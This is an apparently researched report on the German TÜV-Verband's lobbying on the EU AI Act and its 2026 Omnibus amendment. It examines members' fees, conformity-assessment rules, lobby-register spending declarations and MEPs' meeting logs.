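# The TÜV-Verband's lobbying in Brussels on artificial intelligence

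## The TÜV-Verband and its stake in the AI Act

The TÜV-Verband is the association of Germany's TÜV companies, private firms that test, inspect and certify products, vehicles and industrial plant. It represents them before lawmakers and governments in Berlin and Brussels. It has lobbied on the European Union's AI Act, among other laws. The Act sorts AI systems by risk and places its strictest requirements, short of a ban, on high-risk systems. Before a company may sell a high-risk system in the EU, the system must be checked against these requirements. The company may check some systems itself, but for others it must hire an outside testing body, which is the kind of service the TÜV companies sell.

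### The companies and their association

TÜV stands for *Technischer Überwachungsverein*, or technical inspection association. The TÜV Trademark Association, which protects the shared brand, says in *Our members* that the companies began about 150 years ago, when industrial firms in Mannheim founded a society to inspect and insure boilers after a series of steam boiler explosions. Germany's states later assigned regional TÜV organisations to check technical standards, each with a monopoly in its area. Liberalisation ended the monopolies in the 1990s, and some of the organisations merged. Seven groups now own the brand jointly and compete with one another: TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland, TÜV NORD, TÜV Hessen, TÜV Thüringen, TÜV Saarland and TÜV Austria. According to the trademark association, many people mistake these businesses for state institutions.

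Most Germans know the TÜV companies from car inspections. *Members*, an archived page of the European Transport Safety Council, carries an old self-description by the association, then called VdTÜV. The association reported that the companies carried out 10 million periodic vehicle inspections and about 1.4 million driving tests a year in Germany, and together employed over 45,000 people. The figures are undated and probably well out of date, since TÜV SÜD alone now reports about 30,000 employees in some 50 countries.

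The association dates from 1949. On 16 June 2026 it declared 14 members, all of them organisations, in the German Lobbyregister, the public register of lobbying aimed at the Bundestag and the federal government. The register's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) does not name them. The best source for names is *Bericht über die freiwillige Abschlussprüfung des Jahresabschlusses zum 31. Dezember 2025* (2026), by the association's auditor, the accounting firm AWADO, which lists 15 members. A member may have left in the first half of 2026, or the association and its auditor may count differently. Neither document explains the difference, so the table uses the auditor's list of 15 rather than the register's count of 14.

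| Members on 31 December 2025 | Class of membership | Fee for 2025, in euros |
|---|---|---|
| TÜV SÜD AG, TÜV SÜD e.V. and TÜV Technische Überwachung Hessen | TÜV | 1,248,494 (jointly) |
| TÜV NORD AG | TÜV | 1,030,774 |
| TÜV Rheinland AG | TÜV | 984,036 |
| TÜV Saarland e.V. | TÜV | 129,001 |
| TÜV Thüringen e.V. | TÜV | 128,740 |
| BASF SE | Industrial | 59,703 |
| Evonik Industries AG | Industrial | 42,986 |
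| TÜV Austria Holding AG | Extraordinary | 80,000 |
| SVTI, the Swiss association for technical inspections | Extraordinary | 21,000 |
| Technical inspection office of the Bundeswehr | Extraordinary | 21,000 |
| Plant inspection unit of Boehringer Ingelheim | Extraordinary | 4,200 |
| TÜV AI.Lab GmbH | Extraordinary | 4,200 |
| RWTÜV GmbH | Extraordinary | Joined on 17 December 2025 |

The association's members include chemical companies and an army inspection office, but three big testing groups, TÜV SÜD (with Hessen), TÜV NORD and TÜV Rheinland, paid about 87% of all membership fees. People from these groups also hold top posts in the association. The 2026 register entry lists Dirk Stenkamp as chair and Michael Fübi as a deputy chair, and their contact addresses in the Lobbyregister (2024) were at TÜV NORD and TÜV Rheinland.

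Under its statutes, the association supports its members' services and represents their common interests to politicians, governments and ministries. According to its entry in the Lobbyregister, this involves taking an active part in shaping laws and standards. The association also has the task of advising the responsible parliaments, ministries and committees in Germany and the European Union on relevant legislation, to preserve a high level of technical safety and quality. Its other tasks are to help build and run testing, certification and accreditation systems, and to serve the common good in technology selflessly. This last task is a little at odds with representing firms that sell tests, and the entry gives neither priority.

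### The Brussels office

The association's register entries, the audit and its old self-description on the ETSC page do not give the date its Brussels office opened, but the office is probably older than the AI Act. The self-description already places the association in both Berlin and Brussels. It mentions a road safety charter signed in 2004, so it was written that year or later, and it uses the name VdTÜV. The association wrote its present name into its statutes in May 2021, a few weeks after the European Commission proposed the AI Act.

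The association still had the office in 2025, when it spent 49,736 euros on its Brussels premises and 764,228 euros on those in Berlin, according to AWADO. The Brussels figure was a third lower than the 74,588 euros of 2024. Office costs are a poor measure of lobbying. The association employed 35.5 people on average in 2025, but the audit does not break this figure down by city. The association's accounts also list 97,200 euros of income from "technical secretariats of the EU", but nothing there connects these secretariats to AI.

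Johannes Kröhnert is the only head of the Brussels office whose name has turned up. The byline of an undated article by Kröhnert in *Making AI Regulation Ambitious and Future-Proof* gives the post as Head of the Brussels Office. The article responds to the European Parliament's wish to regulate generative AI in the Act, which places it around 2023. In it, Kröhnert asked for independent testing of the most critical AI models, which shows that the head of the office dealt with AI personally.

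Patrick Gilroy, who is based in Berlin, has been the association's Head of AI & Education since 2022, according to the OECD's profile page *Patrick Gilroy*. The role includes following the implementation of the AI Act and the work of TÜV AI.Lab. Gilroy also knows the Brussels scene, having written a doctoral thesis on EU think tanks and held a visiting fellowship at one of them, the Centre for European Policy Studies.

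Both appear among the association's registered lobbyists in Germany in February 2024 and again in August 2026, when the list had 25 names. The register doesn't give these lobbyists' job titles, and it covers only lobbying of the Bundestag and the federal government, so being listed is not evidence of a meeting in Brussels. The association also worked on the AI Act in Berlin, submitting its *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog* (2022) to the Bundestag's digital committee for a hearing on the draft law that September.

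### The law's dates

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The TÜV-Verband's *Empfehlungen zu den AI Act-Trilogverhandlungen* (2023) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, settled its position in December 2022 and that Parliament followed in June 2023. Parliament, Council and Commission then negotiated the final text in meetings called trilogues. TÜV NORD's *Taming AI* (2024) dates the agreement between Parliament and member states to December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. On 19 November 2025 the Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to amend it, and the amendment entered into force in July 2026.

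### How conformity assessment works

Conformity assessment is the process of checking that a product meets its legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. EU law has long required it for machinery, toys and medical devices, and the AI Act extends it to high-risk AI systems. The provider, which is the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, is responsible for the assessment.

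1. The provider identifies the requirements. For high-risk AI they cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
2. The provider sets up a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product, and compiles a technical file to show how the system meets each requirement.
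3. An assessor examines the procedures and the file against the law.
4. If they pass, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking.
5. The provider keeps monitoring the system in use. A substantial modification, such as a change of intended purpose, calls for a new assessment.

Step 3 is the one that matters to the TÜV companies. Under *internal control*, the provider's own staff verify the quality management system, compare the technical file with the requirements and confirm that the design process matches the file's description. No outsider has to see any of this before the product reaches the market, although authorities can ask for the file afterwards.

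Under *third-party assessment*, the provider applies to a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated and that must be independent of the provider. In the AI Act's own version of this procedure, the body audits the quality management system and examines the technical file. Where necessary, it can obtain access to the training and test data, demand further evidence or run tests itself. It then issues a certificate or gives reasons for refusing one, and it returns for periodic audits. The provider pays for the work and keeps the legal responsibility. TÜV SÜD tells its customers that the manufacturer issues the declaration and affixes the marking.

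Notified bodies must be designated before providers can hire them. In November 2025 the European Commission cited delays in designating conformity assessment bodies, and a lack of harmonised standards, among its reasons for amending the Act. Harmonised standards are European technical norms that translate the law's general requirements into testable ones. A provider that follows them is presumed to comply, and they also affect who does the testing.

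### Which AI systems need a notified body

Article 43 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, determines how high-risk AI systems are assessed for conformity. The largest group of systems that need third-party assessment consists of products that already needed it before the Act. Annex I lists EU product laws, and an AI system that is a product covered by one of them, or a safety component of such a product, counts as high-risk only if that law requires third-party assessment. The notified body that carries out this assessment then also checks the AI requirements. In a slide deck on testing AI, DIN, the German standards institute, gives machinery, medical devices and toys as the examples, each labelled as independent third-party testing. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid the notified body by applying harmonised standards in full. If the product includes AI, the manufacturer may do this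 only if it has also applied standards or official specifications that cover the AI requirements.

Article 43 does not apply to AI in vehicles or aircraft. The Act lists these products in a separate part of Annex I and leaves the AI in them to the vehicle and aviation laws. The TÜV companies therefore get no work under Article 43 from cars, the field in which the public knows them best.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses rather than products, and third-party assessment is rare for these uses. Biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions, may need it. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications may choose between internal control and a notified body. Otherwise, it must use a notified body. If the system is for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions, a public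 market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place, so private testers do not get that work.

The provider applies internal control for the remaining uses in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit scoring, law enforcement, migration and the courts.

### A medical device and a recruitment tool

Software that flags signs of a stroke in brain scans for the radiologist, for example, is high-risk under the AI Act because the EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs a diagnosis into a class that requires a notified body. The notified body must now examine the training data and the arrangements for human oversight as well as the clinical evidence, and the manufacturer cannot sell the software until it receives the certificate. The association is familiar with this field. According to its entry in the Lobbyregister, it also organises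 the interest group of Germany's notified bodies for medical devices.

A tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs is also high-risk, and DIN uses personnel software as its example of a system with heavy obligations. The provider must meet the same requirements as the maker of the stroke software. But employment is an Annex III use, so the provider does the assessment itself, signs the declaration and starts selling.

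Suppose a hundred companies make stroke software and another hundred make recruitment tools. The stroke software makers all need a notified body, but they would have needed one without the AI Act, so the Act adds hours to contracts that testing bodies already had. The recruitment firms don't need one. If lawmakers had required third-party assessment for employment tools, those firms would have become a hundred new customers, with follow-up audits for years, even though the requirements on the tools themselves would have stayed the same. The amount of compulsory work the Act creates for TÜV companies therefore depends more on which products need third-party assessment than on how strict the rules are. There is still a case for outside testing, because a provider that assesses its own product has an obvious interest in the result.

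The TÜV companies have prepared for both kinds of demand. In October 2023, five of them founded TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture that, according to TÜV SÜD, develops measurable conformity criteria and test methods for AI and supports work on standards. The lab joined the TÜV-Verband a year later. TÜV SÜD also sells voluntary certificates to manufacturers who want an early opinion on their documentation. These certificates do not entitle a manufacturer to use the CE marking, and the recruitment firms can decline to buy one. In the same announcement, the company states that AI products "in higher risk classes" must go to a notified body. This is broader than Article 43, which does not require a notified body for the recruitment tool even though the tool is high-risk.

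Other testers share this interest. Robert Kilian's statement to the Bundestag, *Nationale Spielräume bei der Umsetzung des europäischen Gesetzes über Künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), has a chapter on AI testing and conformity assessment. Kilian was then both a board member of Germany's AI industry association and chief executive of CertifAI, a company that tests AI.

Standards give notified bodies definite criteria to test against, but they can also reduce demand for testing by letting makers of biometric systems use internal control instead of hiring a notified body. Article 43 allows the Commission to extend third-party assessment to the other uses in Annex III without a full new law, though it must first consider whether notified bodies have the capacity.

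## Spending and staff declared in the lobby registers

Organisations that lobby in Brussels declare their spending and staff in the EU Transparency Register, and those that lobby in Berlin declare them in the German Lobbyregister. The two registers cover different activities, so the TÜV-Verband's German figures cannot substitute for missing EU figures.

Web searches for "TÜV-Verband", "VdTÜV" and "Verband der TÜV" found no entry for the association in the EU register, though one may exist. Its EU costs, staff and Parliament passes remain unknown. Its July 2023 recommendations on the trilogues give contact details for Kröhnert and Gilroy but no EU register number.

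### What the EU register asks for

Parliament, the Council and the Commission agreed the register's rules in 2021. The title of the *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) calls the register mandatory, while Dataharvest's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025), a presentation for journalists, calls it voluntary. Each is partly right, because no law forces an organisation to register before it lobbies, but the institutions require registration for some kinds of access, such as meetings with Commissioners.

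An organisation that lobbies for its own interests estimates what its EU lobbying cost in its last full financial year and declares the bracket that the estimate falls in. It also declares how many people lobby for it and how much working time this takes in full-time equivalents (FTE), so two half-time lobbyists count as 1 FTE. The organisation names the EU laws and policies it is trying to influence, and the register lists the people who hold European Parliament passes on its behalf.

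Volkswagen, for example, declared costs of 2,750,000 to 2,999,999 euros for 2023, according to LobbyFacts' *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft* (2024). It had 59 lobbyists, equal to 16 full-time staff, and four of them held Parliament passes. The brackets are narrower for smaller budgets, but still wide. The consultancy in LobbyFacts' *Hering Schuppener Consulting Corporate Affairs & Public Strategies GmbH (HSCA)* declared 900,000 to 999,999 euros for 2019, so its spending could have varied by almost 100,000 euros without changing its entry.

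Lobbyists supply nearly all of this information themselves. Dataharvest names only two exceptions, the access passes to Parliament and the Commission's lobby meetings. According to a presentation by the Secretariat of the Transparency Register (2025), a joint secretariat of the three institutions runs the register, helps registrants, investigates and applies measures. The secretariat and the management board above it, which consists of the institutions' secretaries-general, both decide by consensus.

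Dataharvest calls the sanctions weak and cites MCC Brussels, a think tank that operated without registering or disclosing its funding. The secretariat opened an investigation only after the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained.

LobbyFacts, run by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, is a searchable copy of the register. Both groups want the EU to make registration legally binding. The copy goes back to February 2012, further than the official site, so it is the better place to look for an old entry under the name VdTÜV. It also reproduces any errors in the original.

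LobbyFacts adds automatic warnings, which can be wrong. The consultancy declared over 900,000 euros, but its page has one warning about costs below 10,000 euros and another about extraordinarily high costs.

Since September 2021, non-commercial organisations have declared their total annual budget instead of their lobbying costs, which further complicates comparisons over time. The TÜV-Verband represents companies, so it presumably has to declare lobbying costs.

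### The association's German declarations

The German register has much narrower cost brackets, 10,000 euros wide, and gives FTE to two decimal places. heise online's *Lobbying* reports that since an update in 2024 the register has shown why lobbyists try to influence the government as well as who they are. Organisations list the legislative projects they work on, upload the statements they send and name the recipients, but they don't have to publish every meeting. The Bundestag administration can fine organisations for false entries and, according to heise online, intends to do so more quickly than before.

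The update made the association's entry much longer. The Lobbyregister's *TÜV-Verband e.V* (2024), from February of that year, has five pages, while its *TÜV-Verband e.V* (2026), from August, has 47, most of them about legislative projects.

The association first joined the German register on 6 January 2022, so the register has no entry from when the Commission proposed the AI Act. No amounts for 2022 or 2023 have been found, although older versions of the entry exist. The February 2024 version covers the financial year 2022, and the Lobbyregister's *TÜV-Verband e.V* (2025), in force in March 2025, should cover 2023.

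For 2024 the association declared spending of between 1.10 and 1.11 million euros and 5.92 full-time equivalent (FTE) staff. For 2025 it declared between 1.12 and 1.13 million euros and 6.33 FTE. Its spending therefore rose by 1% to 3% and its staff time by 7%, though two years are too few to call this a trend.

Dividing the midpoint of the 2025 bracket, 1,125,000 euros, by 6.33 full-time equivalents gives about 178,000 euros each. This amount can include costs other than salaries, such as organising events, which the association counts among its lobbying activities. The ratio is similar to Volkswagen's, whose EU figures for 2023 work out at between 172,000 and 188,000 euros per full-time equivalent.

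The entry names 25 people who lobby for the association, which works out to about a quarter of one of the 6.33 posts each. The work is almost certainly divided unevenly, as the list includes Dirk Stenkamp and Michael Fübi, who run TÜV NORD and TÜV Rheinland, alongside specialists such as Gilroy. The association employed an average of 35.5 people in 2025, so if everyone listed except Stenkamp and Fübi works for it, most of its staff lobby at some point. Counting names would then greatly overstate the size of the lobbying operation.

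The declared costs equalled about 30% of the 3.75 million euros that members paid in fees for 2025. The Lobbyregister entry lists fees first among the association's funding sources, ahead of its commercial activities, but does not link particular income to lobbying.

It is also unclear how much of this lobbying concerned EU law. The association lists EU legislation among its fields of interest. The German register covers lobbying ministers in Berlin on EU laws, which Germany votes on in the Council, but not talks with Commission officials or MEPs about the same laws. The 1.12 to 1.13 million euros may therefore include some lobbying on the AI Act while leaving out the part that took place in Brussels.

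### How much of it concerns AI

The association's August 2026 entry lists 64 legislative projects, at least two of which directly concern AI. One is about the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act (Lobbyregister, 2026). Another, *Auslegung und Anpassung der Durchführungsbestimmungen zum EU AI Act*, is about the rules for implementing the Act (Lobbyregister, 2026). Both were current in late May.

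A third project concerned AI in the approval of automated vehicles. It appeared in the Lobbyregister's *Themenvorschläge des TÜV Verbands zur KI-Regulierung beim automatisierten Fahren bei der Typprüfung* (2025), but the association may since have dropped it from its list.

If every project cost the same, two of the 64 would account for about 3% of the costs for 2025, or some 35,000 euros, and a fifth of a full-time post. But the projects vary greatly in size. In one, the association clarified a term in the vehicle inspection rules after a question from a parliamentary group on historic cars. In another, it lobbies on how Germany and the EU apply the whole Medical Device Regulation. As part of that project, it sent a two-page statement to members and committees of the Bundestag and to six ministries on 7 June 2024.

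AI also comes up in projects that do not mention it in their titles. For example, lobbying on medical devices can affect the market for AI testing, and the association's project on inspecting autonomous vehicles is also a borderline case. Counting such projects would raise the share, but there is no obvious rule for deciding which ones to include.

The association declares a single amount for all its lobbying, so the register doesn't show how much it spends on AI. From the register's set list of fields of interest, it has chosen 39, ranging from nuclear energy to food safety. Several cover digital policy, but none is specific to AI.

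### The TÜV companies' own declarations

Some of the association's members also lobby the Bundestag and the federal government under their own names. TÜV NORD's entry in the Lobbyregister (2026) has figures for 2025. TÜV Rheinland's figures for 2024 are in the June version of its entry (Lobbyregister, 2026), and its figures for 2025 are in the September version (Lobbyregister, 2026).

| Organisation | Year | Declared costs in Germany, in euros | FTE | Cost per FTE, in euros |
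|---|---|---|---|---|
| TÜV-Verband | 2024 | 1.10 to 1.11 million | 5.92 | about 187,000 |
| TÜV-Verband | 2025 | 1,120,001 to 1,130,000 | 6.33 | about 178,000 |
| TÜV NORD | 2025 | 630,001 to 640,000 | 1.50 | about 423,000 |
| TÜV Rheinland | 2024 | 340,001 to 350,000 | 0.00 | – |
| TÜV Rheinland | 2025 | 300,001 to 310,000 | 0.00 | – |

No figures for TÜV SÜD's declared spending or full-time-equivalent staff have been found. The Lobbyregister (2026) lists 27 lobbyists for the company in June 2026, two more than the TÜV-Verband has. TÜV SÜD also commissions others to lobby for it, whereas the association declares that it does all its lobbying itself.

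TÜV NORD's cost per FTE is more than twice the association's, so a large part of its declared costs is probably something other than its lobbyists' pay. At TÜV Rheinland, almost all of the declared costs must be something else. The company names one lobbyist, its chief executive Michael Fübi, and declares 0.00 FTE. Read literally, that means he spent no more than about a day a year lobbying for the company.

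TÜV Rheinland's declared lobbying costs may include part of its fee to the association, which was 984,036 euros for 2025. If the company counted 30% of the fee as lobbying, the same as the association's ratio of lobbying costs to fees, it would declare about 295,000 euros, which is close to the amount it did declare. The match could be a coincidence, especially since TÜV Rheinland's costs fell by about 40,000 euros from 2024 while the association's rose.

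If the explanation is right, though, the same 295,000 euros appear in the register twice. TÜV Rheinland declares them when it pays its fee, and the association declares them again when it spends the money on lobbying. Adding the two declarations would overstate what the TÜV companies spent on lobbying. The same could happen with TÜV SÜD and TÜV NORD, which also pay the association large fees.

The association and TÜV Rheinland also share a lobbyist, Fübi, who is one of the association's 25 and the company's only one. TÜV Rheinland lists its own project on the AI Act amendment, the Lobbyregister's *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026). In the project description, the company writes that "the TÜV-Verband" is pressing for clear rules, which suggests it copied the association's text. The two entries may therefore describe a single lobbying effort.

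Other bodies make the total still harder to work out. The Lobbyregister has a separate entry, *Erfahrungsaustauschkreis der zugelassenen Überwachungsstellen (EK ZÜS)* (2025), for a group of approved inspection bodies. The group's address is the association's Berlin office. The association, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland also belong to the TIC Council, the Brussels-based international federation of testing, inspection and certification companies. Any fees they pay to the federation could lead to the same double counting in the EU register.

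### The largest EU lobbying budgets

In February 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *The EU's lobby league table* counted 162 companies and trade associations that each declared at least 1 million euros a year in EU lobbying costs. Together they spent at least 343 million euros, a third more than in 2020. The 2026 comparison lists 173 organisations with a total of 381.75 million euros, an average of about 2.2 million euros.

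These totals are probably too low. Both are exact multiples of 250,000 euros, which is what adding up the lower ends of the register's brackets would produce, and they leave out every organisation that declared less than 1 million euros. They cover all subjects, not just AI.

An organisation that spent as much on EU lobbying as the TÜV-Verband spends on lobbying in Germany would only just qualify for the comparison and would account for about 0.3% of the 2026 total. It is not known whether the TÜV-Verband spends more or less than that in Brussels. In the 2025 edition, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that the biggest spenders came from technology, energy, banking and chemicals. The technology companies include AI developers, for which compulsory outside testing would be a cost.

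## Recorded meetings with Commission officials and MEPs

European Commission officials and members of the European Parliament (MEPs) publish logs of their meetings with organisations. Lobby registers record what organisations spend but not these meetings. Searches of five MEPs' logs covering the Omnibus negotiations of 2025–2026 found no meetings on any subject with the TÜV-Verband or an individual TÜV company. The TIC Council, the testing industry's international federation, does appear in the logs. The Commission's logs and most MEPs' logs have not been checked, so the TÜV-Verband may well have had meetings these searches missed.

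### Who has to publish meetings

Since late 2014, Commissioners, the advisers in their cabinets and the directors-general who head the Commission's departments have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. Until 2025 this duty covered only about 400 people. During the AI Act negotiations they included Thierry Breton, the Commissioner for the internal market, and Margrethe Vestager, the Commissioner for digital policy. The directors, heads of unit and policy officers below the directors-general could meet a testing association without publishing anything.

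In January 2025 the Commission extended the duty to publish meetings to its managers, bringing the number of officials covered to about 1,500, and began to require minutes. The change came shortly after Henna Virkkunen took over digital policy and Stéphane Séjourné took over industrial policy, and it applied throughout the Omnibus negotiations. Policy officers without a management post still don't have to publish their meetings.

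The extension makes the two periods hard to compare. A lobbyist who met the same head of unit twice a year throughout would have no recorded meetings before 2025 and two a year afterwards. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear* (2026) counted 27,523 Commission meetings from December 2024 to late May 2026, more than in the whole previous five-year mandate. The monthly average rose from fewer than 460 to over 1,500, which Transparency International EU attributes to the new rules. The increase came quickly. Trindade Pereira's *Who has the Commission had meetings with* (2025) already reported 5,813 meetings by 7 April 2025.

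Since 2019, Parliament has required rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs and committee chairs to publish their meetings with lobbyists about the laws they handle. A rapporteur leads Parliament's work on a law, and shadow rapporteurs follow it for the other political groups. Since November 2023, every MEP has had to publish scheduled meetings with lobbyists about parliamentary business.

The second duty came a month before negotiators agreed on the AI Act. For most of the negotiations, an ordinary committee member could have met the TÜV-Verband and proposed an amendment it had drafted without publishing anything about the meeting.

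### The AI Act negotiations, 2021–2024

Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache were Parliament's co-rapporteurs on the AI Act, and Axel Voss and Svenja Hahn were among the shadow rapporteurs. All four had to publish their meetings on the Act. Searches for "TÜV-Verband", "VdTÜV", "Verband der TÜV" and "TÜV Association" found no entry from these years, but they also found no complete log for any of the four, or for Breton, Vestager, their cabinets or their directors-general. It is therefore unknown whether the association had a published meeting with any of them.

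Transparency International EU's *SME Europe meetings* (2025) lists the meetings of one business group, including three with Voss on AI. Voss logged the first two, in June and December 2021, as an ordinary MEP, before ordinary MEPs were required to log meetings. The third, on 7 September 2022, was about the AI Act, and Voss logged it as a shadow rapporteur. Because Voss was publishing AI meetings at the time, the full log from those years is a good place to look for the TÜV-Verband.

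In July 2022, Transparency International EU complained in *Who has been lobbying the European Commission* that only a fraction of EU policy-makers published their meetings.

### The Omnibus negotiations, 2025–2026

More records are available for the amendment. Stieffatre's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament* lists two rapporteurs, Michael McNamara for the civil liberties committee and Arba Kokalari for the internal market committee, and 12 shadow rapporteurs. An independent website republishes records of the meetings that MEPs have declared since July 2024.

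The searches covered four of these 14 MEPs, using the mpoftheweek.pages.dev pages *Michael McNamara* (2026), *Brando Benifei* (2026), *Axel Voss* (2026) and *Markéta Gregorová* (2026). They also covered a fifth MEP, using the same site's *Vivien Costanzo* (2026). Costanzo logged Omnibus meetings on transport as a rapporteur, presumably for an opinion from the transport committee.

| MEP | Role on the Omnibus | Period searched | Meetings in the whole log | Meetings logged under the Omnibus's procedure number |
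|---|---|---|---|---|
| McNamara | Rapporteur | September 2024 to May 2026 | 187 | 19 |
| Benifei | Shadow rapporteur | September 2024 to May 2026 | 199 | 2 |
| Voss | Shadow rapporteur | July 2024 to November 2025 | 149 | 0 |
| Gregorová | Shadow rapporteur | January 2025 to May 2026 | 163 | 5 |
| Costanzo | Rapporteur (transport) | August 2024 to March 2026 | 161 | 6 |

Voss's log lists 149 meetings over 16 months, the last on 24 November 2025, five days after the Commission proposed the Omnibus. It lists none from then until the website's update of 8 June 2026, although Voss became a shadow rapporteur on the Omnibus in February 2026. Voss may have met no lobbyists for more than six months or may not have declared the meetings. The copy of the log could also be incomplete.

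Kokalari's log is probably the most important of the ten still unchecked, because Kokalari was the other rapporteur and the internal market committee deals with product rules. Hahn, a German shadow rapporteur on the same committee, would also have been an obvious contact for the association. The Commission logs of Virkkunen, Séjourné, their cabinets and their departments are also unchecked. Integrity Watch, Transparency International EU's searchable database, would be a good starting point. According to *New data, more corporate access* (Kergueno, 2025), the database has included meetings held by Commission managers since April 2025.

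### Meetings held by the TIC Council and other organisations

The TÜV-Verband belongs to 17 organisations, according to its entry in the Lobbyregister (2026). At least three of them had logged meetings on AI with the five MEPs: the TIC Council, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) and the Federation of German Industries (BDI). The table also includes RINA, an Italian certification group with no known link to the association, because it is in a similar business.

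| Date | Organisation | MEP | Capacity | Stated subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2025 | BDI, with more than 100 others | Voss | Rapporteur | Copyright and generative AI |
| 21 May 2025 | TIC Council | McNamara | Member | AI Act Standardisation Process |
| 1 September 2025 | TIC Council, with more than 100 others | Voss | Rapporteur | Copyright and generative AI |
| 23 September 2025 | RINA | Benifei | Member | AI Industrial Development |
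| 9 December 2025 | RINA | Benifei | Member | AI Policy |
| 12 February 2026 | ETSC | Costanzo | Rapporteur | Exchange on AI in Transport and AI Omnibus |
| 16 April 2026 | TIC Council | McNamara | Rapporteur | AI Omnibus |

The meeting on 16 April 2026 is the closest thing in these logs to a TÜV meeting on the Omnibus. It was the last of 19 meetings on the amendment that McNamara logged up to May. McNamara named the federation but not the attendees, so TÜV staff may have attended.

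The TIC Council's May 2025 meeting was also closely related to the TÜV companies' business, because it was about writing the harmonised standards that notified bodies will test against. The Commission had not yet proposed the Omnibus.

Voss's two entries are much weaker evidence of lobbying on AI testing. Both meetings were about copyright, and each entry lists over a hundred organisations, many of them publishers, broadcasters and music companies. The chemical company BASF, a member of the TÜV-Verband, is on the September list. Treating every contact by a fellow member or federation as TÜV lobbying would produce a long list of meetings unrelated to testing.

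The ETSC, a road safety group, met Costanzo on the same day as the car parts supplier Bosch, the truck maker Einride and the digital industry association Bitkom. The TÜV-Verband has an interest in how authorities approve automated vehicles, but nothing in the log connects it to this meeting.

The table omits the TIC Council's meeting with Gregorová on 13 April 2026 because its stated subject was cybersecurity certification. Gregorová was also a shadow rapporteur on the AI Omnibus, so AI may have come up, but there is no evidence that it did.

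The TÜV-Verband was working on the Omnibus at this time. On 16 February 2026 it declared a project on the amendment in the Lobbyregister. The project description includes following the trilogue, but the entry covers only the association's lobbying in Berlin.

### How a search can miss a meeting

The European Parliament warns that searching for an organisation by its suggested name or register number will not necessarily find all its recorded meetings, because MEPs can type in a name freely or leave out the number. Searches by procedure number usually find no meetings from before March 2022, when the data format changed and the AI Act had already been under negotiation for almost a year.

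McNamara's log lists the same federation under two names. The April 2026 meeting is under "TIC Council", with a link to the EU Transparency Register. The May 2025 meeting is under "Testing, Inspection and Certification Council" and is marked "not in register". A search for "TIC Council" would find only the 2026 meeting. The federation does have a register number, which it gives in a strategy paper (TIC Council, 2026). The log also lists OpenAI both as registered and as not in the register.

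The TÜV-Verband is especially easy to miss in a search by name, because it has an older name and an English one, and an MEP's office could write TÜV as "TUV" or "TUEV". The share of meetings with a match in the register ranges from 32% in Costanzo's log to 73% in Voss's, so a search by register number would cover only part of each log. Some of the unmatched meetings are with embassies, public authorities and others that do not need to register.

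In the website's copy, two entries about AI also lack an organisation's name, one from McNamara's log on 4 February 2026 and the other from Benifei's on 3 March 2025. Both are marked as registered, and the first is about the Omnibus. Readers would have to check Parliament's own pages to be certain which organisations were involved.

### Contacts that the logs leave out

The rules also leave many contacts out of the logs. Before 2025, most meetings with Commission staff below director-general were not published, including those with the people who drafted the AI Act. Emails and phone calls with MEPs' assistants are normally not logged either. Assistants often prepare amendments, so an association that sends one a well-drafted paragraph may not need to meet the MEP.

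The Commission's and Parliament's logs also leave out lobbyists' meetings with national ministries, which prepare their countries' positions in the Council. The TÜV-Verband has its main office in Berlin and can try to influence Germany's vote on an EU law without contacting anyone in Brussels.

The logs also contain little about what people said. Parliament's entries give a subject, often in only a few words. A meeting listed as "AI Omnibus" could have involved a request for more third-party assessment, a complaint about slow designation of notified bodies or a general introduction. The Commission's minutes should provide more detail about its meetings since 2025, but they do not cover the AI Act negotiations.

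Requests for documents may not provide the missing information. Parliament told one applicant that it holds no documents on meetings in MEPs' own offices. If an MEP's staff took notes at such a meeting, a request to Parliament would not produce them.

### Why the number of meetings does not measure influence

The number of recorded meetings is an unreliable measure of an organisation's power, because it depends partly on how carefully officials and MEPs keep their logs. If the TIC Council had met Voss about the Omnibus in March 2026, the copied log would not show it.

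A meeting is also evidence of access, not agreement. McNamara, the rapporteur, had one Omnibus meeting each with the TIC Council, the technology industry group Orgalim and the home appliance group APPLiA. Testing companies earn money from third-party assessment, which manufacturers pay for. The equal number of meetings does not show whose arguments McNamara found more convincing. More meetings with one group might only mean that it needed several attempts to make its case.

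A short list of meetings is also poor evidence that the TÜV-Verband lacks influence. The association can leave meetings to the TIC Council, work through the German government or send its proposals in writing. It may also have little need to lobby on a point where a rapporteur already agrees with it. Each meeting counts as one entry, although a conversation just before negotiators settle a disputed paragraph could matter more than a dozen introductory meetings.

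## Positions on AI testing and the federations that shared them

The TÜV-Verband's central demand on AI was for a notified body to check every high-risk system. Lawmakers rejected this in the AI Act of 2024 and did not return to it in the Digital Omnibus on AI. The association had more success on how member states designate notified bodies and on whether AI in regulated products stays under the Act.

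### The demands of July 2023

No copy of the TÜV-Verband's response to the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act has been found. The association probably did respond, because it wrote in July 2023 that it had already taken extensive positions on the Act. Its recommendations for the trilogues, published that month, are the fullest early record of its positions.

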